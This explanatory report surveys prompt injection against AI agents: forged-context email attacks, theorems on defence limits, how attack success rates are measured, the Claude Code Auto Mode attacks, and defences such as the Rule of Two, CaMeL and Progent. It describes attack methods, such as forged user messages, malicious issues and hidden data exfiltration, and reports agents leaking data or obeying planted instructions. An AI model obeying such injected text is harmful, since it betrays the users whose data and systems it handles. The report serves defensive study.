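They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may share it. An attacker can give an assistant false information about any of these.

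In the main experiment, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. The attacker got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant's system prompt told it to act without asking the user first, so the figure doesn't apply to products that ask for confirmation.

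Training against injections may not help with such cases. When the user had authorised only reading, SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, while the original Llama replied to 54.0%. The gap was about as wide for emails without a false claim, so SecAlign seems to have become worse at respecting the user's limits in general. This may be because its training assumed that nothing outside the prompt could justify an action.

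Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof. Imagine two situations in which an assistant sees exactly the same thing, including the results of any checks. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the context. If the assistant acts with probability p in one situation, it must act with probability p in the other. It wrongly obeys the attacker with probability p and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. Since

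p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of these error rates is 50% or higher. A cleverer model would do no better, because the two situations contain no difference for it to notice.

The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge won't be true of every deployment. A reliable check removes the problem, such as looking up the approval in the finance system, verifying a cryptographic signature or asking the user. The "always" in their title therefore rests on a judgement that attackers can invent more kinds of false claim than any set of checks will cover. This is plausible for an assistant that deals with whatever arrives by email, but much less so for one that only pays invoices matching an existing purchase order.

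### What the defense trilemma covers

*The Defense Trilemma* concerns a wrapper, which is software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the model's behaviour is when it receives prompt x, and let scores below a threshold τ count as safe. The wrapper turns x into D(x). The theorem proves that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- continuity, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
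- preservation of ordinary use, meaning that D(x) = x for every safe prompt;
- complete safety, meaning that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The proof assumes that f is continuous and that the prompts form a connected space, which roughly means that a path of small changes leads from any prompt to any other. Along a path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves every prompt unchanged until the first one that isn't safe. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must leave that prompt unchanged too. That prompt scores exactly τ, which isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't completely safe.

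Such borderline failures may be harmless, but a stronger version of the theorem guarantees that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. This version requires the further assumption that the danger score rises faster near the boundary than the wrapper can lower it. Proof-checking software has verified the mathematics, so the theorem's relevance to a defender depends on which real defences meet its assumptions.

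Most defences fall outside the theorem. The paper's list of exemptions includes training the model, changing its architecture, blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers, checks on outputs, combinations of defences, and human review. An input detector that blocks everything above a cut-off is exempt because a tiny change in wording can switch its decision from allow to block. Hierarchy training and adversarial training are exempt because they change the model, and therefore the function f.

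Real prompts are also made of separate tokens, so no path between them is truly continuous. The paper therefore includes a second theorem for finite sets, which shows that a completely safe wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This loses information, but a filter is meant to replace attacks with something harmless.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with no unsafe responses. In one set of tests with the threshold τ set at 0.5, no prompt pushed GPT-5 Mini above it. In a smaller run with a stricter threshold of 0.3, half of the 14 points tested were unsafe. Whether training has removed the unsafe region therefore depends on how much misbehaviour the operator will tolerate and which prompts the testers try.

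### Whether stronger models will recognise manipulation

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human employee can, but adds that relying on this won't always be feasible or affordable. It also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

There is reason to expect improvement, because a more capable model could notice more of the details that might alert a careful employee, such as an unusual request, dates that don't fit or a sender who has never asked for such a thing before. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results offer some support. Emails written to deceive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% of cases, but on the newer GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an outside message the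 user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

Seeing a history of legitimate requests also reduced the share of out-of-scope requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out, from 29.9% to 7.0%. These comparisons involve only a few models, and a 63.3% success rate is still very high for emails that the attacker had tailored to a different model.

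If OpenAI is right, persuasive emails should fool each new generation of models less often, and eventually fool models less often than people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that attackers will respond to stronger models by moving from familiar injection patterns to false claims about context. They expect that autonomous agents will still either act on some of these claims or block some genuine requests. They also expect longer memories to help defenders as well as attackers. An attacker who can influence early conversations may establish a false history to exploit later.

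Both predictions could come true. A more capable model might notice that a forged message contradicts the rest of the mailbox, or look up an approval before acting on it. But it still couldn't tell a true claim from a false one if all the information available to it were the same in both cases. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving weak and strong models the same mixture of true and false claims, with and without a way to check them. If strong models did well only when they could check, a company would gain more from connecting its assistant to reliable records than from waiting for a better model.

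## How is resistance to attack measured, and how resistant are current products?

Suppliers that train models against injections usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, according to VentureBeat.

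### One attempt or a hundred

A test normally consists of scenarios, each combining an ordinary user request, a place where an outsider can plant text, and an action the attacker wants. The per-attempt rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The rate over k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. An attacker who can email a company every day gets many attempts, so the rate over k attempts is usually more useful to a defender.

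With independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the rate over k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Real success rates can be well below the formula's predictions. In November 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks from a public arena where thousands of red teamers had refined their methods, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

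Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes two versions of this test. One used only indirect injections, and the other added direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised every success rate. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from, so 4.7% may not be the rate for indirect injections alone.

The formula overestimates the success rate because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose no attack ever works in 37% of scenarios, while each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for a single attempt, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or about 34%, over ten attempts, and 63% over a hundred. These rates are close to the measured results, though other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would also come close.

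It's therefore risky to extrapolate. In the invented case, the rate would never exceed 63%, however many times the attacker tried. But if attacks on some of the "safe" scenarios succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the rate would keep rising slowly, and a test that stopped at a hundred attempts would hardly show it. The average also doesn't show which scenarios are weak, and a company whose product resembles one of them faces a higher risk than the average suggests.

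### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, but a defence can score well just by recognising the wording of the listed attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

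One of the 12 was spotlighting, the method of marking untrusted text that had done so well in Microsoft's original tests. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. An automated search that adapted to the defences raised the rate above 95% for both. People in an online contest also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

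Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and some of the methods needed access to the model's internals. They were testing whether attackers could break a defence at all, not what resources it would take. Their results are strong evidence that the original scores were misleading, but weaker evidence that an ordinary criminal would reach a 90% success rate.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest, automated attacker. It has no information about which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask, and its only feedback is whether each planted text worked. It uses a commercial language model to suggest revisions and stops after a few rounds. Almost anyone who can post a hotel review and pay for model access could carry out this kind of attack.

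Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard, a detector built to catch injections, showed the largest difference between static and adaptive attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, it stopped all the static attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on that agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of these except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls instead of looking for injections.

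Attacks also worked far more often when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message required, than when the user named an action. Ma and colleagues point out that people typically give agents loosely specified tasks, because they delegate to avoid spelling everything out. A benchmark that uses mostly precise requests will therefore tend to overstate a product's resistance to attack.

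Adaptive testing also has limits, since the result depends on the attacker's skill. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

People remain better than software at finding some attacks, so Gray Swan also runs public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

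Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness increased only weakly with capability. The researchers found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas when the contest closed.

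These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and look at the agent's response before asking for a judgement. In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judgement. Both figures are correct, and a supplier could publish either as its "attack success rate".

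Participants could read the conversation they were planting text in, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would seldom know so much. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over participants of very mixed skill, a few of whom had an outsized influence on the results, and the most skilled would presumably do better than the average.

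The organisers gave AI companies the successful attacks on their own models and on models with public weights. This helps the companies fix weaknesses, but it also means that a later model may have been trained on some of the attacks in a later benchmark, or on similar ones.

### Published scores for recent models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results. Its system cards report results separately for coding, graphical interfaces and browsers, and often give rates with and without the product's safeguards around the model. VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the Opus 4.8 card that other developers didn't break down their results by setting.

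| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, graphical interface, no extended thinking | 1 | 0.71% | 0.32% | Anthropic |
| The same | 200 | 28.6% | 14.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with thinking | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |

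The graphical interface test probably had only 14 scenarios, since all the figures for 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of zero even without safeguards, but zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, adding safeguards appeared to raise the rate from 85.7% to 92.9%, which would be a difference of one scenario.

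The table also does not show that Opus 4.6 was less robust than Opus 4.5, because the attacker may have improved instead. Anthropic had said after the Opus 4.5 results that it would develop stronger attacks.

Browsers have been a particular weakness. VentureBeat reports that professional red teamers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and that 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them, also across 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%. The improvement since Opus 4.8 looks large, although The Decoder doesn't specify whether its percentages count attempts or scenarios.

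OpenAI relies more on GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For direct attacks, the figure was 99.99%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so these scores partly measure how well a model learned to resist attacks like those in its training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded less often against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, than against Sol (2.94% versus 3.77%).

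Both companies also publish results from Gray Swan's newer benchmark of indirect injections. Over 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between them, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's test drew on 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026, while Anthropic's used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, as the Japanese site TechFeed reports.

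Benchmarks also have to be replaced as models improve. TechFeed reports that this one replaced the test on which Opus 4.5 had scored 63% over a hundred attempts, because later Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. A buyer tracking a supplier's progress over several years will therefore find few directly comparable scores.

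A model with a good average can still fail badly in an unfamiliar situation. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task encountered a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time, although it resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in use.

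Coding agents did worse still on IssueTrojanBench, a July 2026 benchmark described by Vaughan (2026). It put malicious requests into issues that developers ask agents to work on. Over 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. One reason is probably that the agent is supposed to act on the issue, so training a model to ignore instructions in outside content gives less protection. Vaughan reports that the model's own refusal was the main defence and that the software around it contributed less.

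None of these scores applies to a model's successor. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse some requests that its predecessors had refused, and resistance to injections could decline in the same way. Someone buying Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 needs results for that model, in the product and configuration they plan to use.

### The zero for Claude Code's Auto Mode

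Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own environment. Other checks scan incoming text for injections and warn the model. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most new sessions would use Auto Mode from August 14.

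To support the change, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's equivalent feature, and 19.03% of the time with full access and no review. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its feature, which might change the result.

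Even if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb for 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, that is 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the 720 attempts would count as only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%.

The scenarios are also a weak test of Auto Mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it. With all permission checks bypassed, the average attack success rate against those models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

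Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, which would make the zero result more impressive. But Anthropic has had time to correct the weaknesses of Opus 4.7, while OpenAI had no particular reason to look for them.

Other tests in Anthropic's announcement better show how the classifier performs alone. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each person saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

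Before Anthropic published these figures, its employee Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Soon afterwards, on August 12, the outside researcher veganmosfet (2026) reported an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode that worked in 6 of 10 trials (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*).

Two weeks later Johann Rehberger, a security researcher with a long record of finding injection flaws, published another. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main version, and three and four in five for two others. Headlines gave these results as 60% to 80%. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, though even 15% is far above zero. Rehberger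 called the results representative of a motivated attack but "not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Rehberger's attack led Claude Code to download an archive and run code that looked harmless but loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

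A commenter called hyperpape objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". Hyperpape is right. Trajectory Labs measured resistance to injected instructions, and Rehberger's attack didn't use them, so it doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result of zero. Veganmosfet's experiment challenges that result more directly, since it was presented as prompt injection.

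The distinction matters less to the developer whose computer runs the malicious code. Someone who reads "0%" is likely to conclude that hostile web pages can't harm them, and Rehberger's attack shows that they can. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a flaw. By Rehberger's account, the company replied that Auto Mode was working as designed, as a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier. "Best-effort" is a fair description of a classifier, and Anthropic's announcement did say that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk and that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the announcement also said that no attack had succeeded, which suggests stronger protection than "best-effort" does.

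### What a buyer can infer from a score

Scores are most useful for choosing between products tested against the same attacks under the same conditions. A model that attackers break in 2% of scenarios over 15 attempts is very probably a safer choice than one they break in 27% of the same scenarios. A difference of one or two percentage points means little when the test had 28 scenarios, and comparing results from two suppliers' own tests is even less informative.

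Reports of an attack success rate should include the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Ma and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested either remained insecure or considerably reduced usefulness.

No published score gives the probability of a breach, which also depends on how often people attack and what the product can access. Multiplying a score by the number of hostile messages doesn't reliably predict how many will succeed either. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 5,000 employees whose assistants all run the same model, with an attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt. On average, the attack would succeed on ten assistants. But because the assistants share the same weaknesses, the email is more likely to fail on almost all of them or succeed on a large number.

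A company can learn more by attacking its own product, with its own tools, permissions and typical requests. Dziemian and colleagues have released the software from their contest without most of the attacks, so a security team can supply its own. The testers should be free to revise their attacks and try each scenario many times. If every attack fails, the company has learned roughly how much effort an attacker would need using the same methods. A different method might still work, so the company needs to decide what the assistant would be able to do if an attack succeeded.

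## How can the system around the model limit the damage of a successful attack?

Even if some attacks get through, the operator can limit what a hijacked assistant can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted text that an agent has read to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents could still do useful work.

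### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One option is to remove at least one part of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The email assistant has the first two as soon as it can read the inbox, which holds both the worker's secrets and strangers' messages. Its "send message" tool provides the third, as would any feature that loads an image or shows a link for the worker to click.

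Users can also create the trifecta by accident. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets people connect tools from different suppliers to one assistant. A worker might add separate tools for email, internal files and browsing. Each supplier can secure its own tool, but none controls the combination. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

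Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The phrase "change state" makes the rule broader than Willison's, because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data out. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta's main example is an email bot, and the operator of the worker's assistant has the same three choices.

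| What the operator restricts | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | A trusted sender forwards a stranger's text or loses control of an account |
| Private data | The assistant works in a test mailbox with nothing sensitive in it | Very little, but the assistant can't help with the worker's real mail |
| Outside action | The assistant sends only to trusted recipients, or after the worker approves the draft | The assistant gives a false summary, or the worker approves a draft without reading it |

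Restricting an assistant's outside actions is probably the only practical choice for most workers, since the assistant has to read a supplier's email to help answer it.

An agent can also switch between configurations during a session if it does so in a safe order. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web without access to company data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening any internal files. Its context might still contain an instruction from a web page, but the agent would have no way to send the files out. Meta adds that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that operators still need least privilege.

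### Six patterns for building an agent

The Rule of Two treats the agent as a single unit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that control how untrusted text moves inside the agent.

The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and opening the password page. Instructions planted in the order data can't reach the model, but the chatbot also can't answer questions about that data.

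In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any tool results. If a worker asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan contains one calendar lookup and one email to that manager. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another email, though it can change what the email to the manager says.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a narrow answer. For instance, a system that collects this month's invoices can use one model per file to classify it as an invoice or not. Another model then emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but that file can't affect how the system treats the others.

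The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is a more general version. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by variable name, and ordinary software fills in the contents when it makes the tool call. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program.

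Context minimisation is a defence against manipulative text from the user. For example, if a customer asks for a car quote and tries to talk the chatbot into a discount, the software turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They think such an assistant is very unlikely to need untrusted text to choose its actions, so a fixed plan would barely reduce its usefulness. However, an attacker could still influence what an action contains. If a worker has the assistant draft a reply to an attacker's message, hidden instructions in that message could make the model encode confidential details in the draft using invisible characters.

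### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the worker types "send Bob the file he asked for".

The planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

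```
message = latest_email(sender="Bob")
wanted  = quarantined_model("Which file does the sender want?", message)
file    = find_file(wanted)
send_email(to=address_book("Bob"), attachment=file)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. It fetches Bob's email and stores it under the name `message`, without showing it to the planning model. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a file name. It has no tools, so it can only produce text.

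The interpreter also attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for combining labels in FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. If a result depends on values x and y, then

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

writers(result) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

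Only people allowed to read both x and y may read the result, and anyone who could have written either might have influenced it. In the example, the file name's label shows that Bob's email influenced the name.

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. For `send_email`, a sensible policy might require that the address came from the worker's address book and that Bob is allowed to read the file. If either condition fails, the software blocks the call or asks the worker whether to allow it.

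Suppose Bob's email quotes a message from an outsider, with hidden text telling the assistant to send the payroll file to another address. The planning model never receives this text, and its program sends only one email, to Bob. The quarantined model may follow the hidden instruction, but its output can't add a step or change the recipient. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. If the program contains branches, untrusted data can still affect which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

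The hidden text could also make the quarantined model return the name of the payroll file, so the program tries to send payroll data to Bob. The check on readers stops this if Bob isn't allowed to see the file. If he is allowed, he receives the wrong attachment, which matters much more if an attacker controls his account.

A stricter policy could require the file name to come from a trusted source. But Bob specifies the file only in his email, so that policy would block the worker's request as well as the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this the deepest open problem for such systems, because untrusted text has to determine a consequential action. The usual solution is to ask the user.

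### False content in permitted data

An attacker may not need to change the agent's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles a dispute over damaged goods. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99 as the correct figure. The agent is supposed to call the refund tool, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't prevent the attack. A policy that accepts the amount only from the order record would.

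Such a policy requires someone to decide in advance which source has authority over each value. Sometimes that source is unreliable. If a manager asks why the buyer wants a refund, the answer has to come from the buyer, and a label can't show whether the buyer is lying.

CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Its designers showed that data could also leak indirectly. For example, an attacker could make the program fail only if a secret has a certain value, so anyone who can see whether it failed learns something about the secret.

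### Attack success and completed tasks

FIDES resembles CaMeL but doesn't require a complete program at the start. The planning model works step by step and receives tool results directly if they are trustworthy enough. The software hides the rest in variables. If the planning model needs a fact from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted. For example, it can check whether the email requests a meeting, and a yes or no answer leaves hardly any room for an injection.

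Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against rules, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

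meaning that they allow nothing new. Logic-solving software checks this condition, and any expansion needs approval. An injection that fools the language model can therefore produce a request for more access, but can't grant it.

Multi-CaMeL deals with agents that pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agents that fetched and summarised the data kept it away from their planning models. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its instructions and emailed the data to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result.

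The table combines results from the defences' designers with later tests by others. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. AgentDyn (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks. In each pair of figures, the one before the semicolon is for the agent without the defence.

| System and test | Attack success | Tasks completed | Source |
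|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Not given; 0% | 84%; 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn with GPT-4o | 37.8%; 0% | 53.3%; 0% | Li and colleagues |
| CaMeL, false content | 17.0%; 1.3% | 95.3%; 13.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 152 attacks; none | 84.3%; 50.0% | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent, AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9%; 1.0% | Little change | Shi and colleagues |
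| Progent, part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%; 4.2% | 45.2%; 27.1% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent, AgentDyn with GPT-4o | 37.8%; 1.7% | 53.3%; 6.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Progent, false content | 17.0%; 15.4% | 95.3%; 74.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL, five models | 12.9%; 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer, on a separate benchmark | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

The FIDES result for completed tasks is an average over the four parts of AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but in that comparison both agents are subject to the security policies. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. In banking, the rate falls from 98.8% to 52.5%, partly because many of those tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues regard blocking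 such tasks as the intended behaviour.

Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent with an adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised step so that the rule-writing model would permit it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard ones, perhaps because the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey.

This is encouraging because many filters and prompting methods have done badly against adaptive attackers. But the researchers used one weak model, one attack template and eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products that use the same general approach.

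It is unclear whether an attack could succeed using only tools that the rules allow. The false-content tests that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026 come close to answering this. Progent barely reduced the attack success rate, and in the runs they examined in detail, it blocked only 6% to 8% of the tampered calls. By contrast, a filter that removes suspicious passages from tool results cut attack success to 6.6%, while the agent still completed 98.0% of ordinary tasks. Nobody had optimised the attacks against that filter, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Still, an operator has good reason to combine content filters with limits on actions.

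Most of Multi-CaMeL's reduction in attack success came from giving each agent ordinary CaMeL, which cut the rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Its new feature, separating the channels, removed the remaining successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues used fixed attacks, all of which GPT-5.5 resisted without any defence. They also ran the agents without data policies, so they tested protection of the plan but not of the values passed to each tool.

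Adapting one of these designs may lose its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked an agent's shell commands, and neither clearly reduced attack success. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, so a company that builds something similar should test its own version. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a useful test that inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were already fully compromised. The outcome then depends mainly on the controls, whereas in an ordinary test a resistant model can make weak controls look effective.

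### Accounts, sandboxes and allow lists

Many companies can't rebuild a product around a special interpreter, but they can restrict the accounts and computers that an agent uses. They can start by giving each agent its own account. If the email assistant logs in as the worker, it can do everything the worker can. An administrator can give a separate account access to fewer folders and switch it off without locking the worker out.

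An agent that serves many customers also needs to act with the authority of the customer it is talking to, just as the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's bills needed to act with the authority of its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a shop's chatbot should ask customers for their credentials before it files a return, or that the software should block access to other customers' data for the whole session. Then, even if a customer persuaded the model to return a stranger's order, the order system would reject the request.

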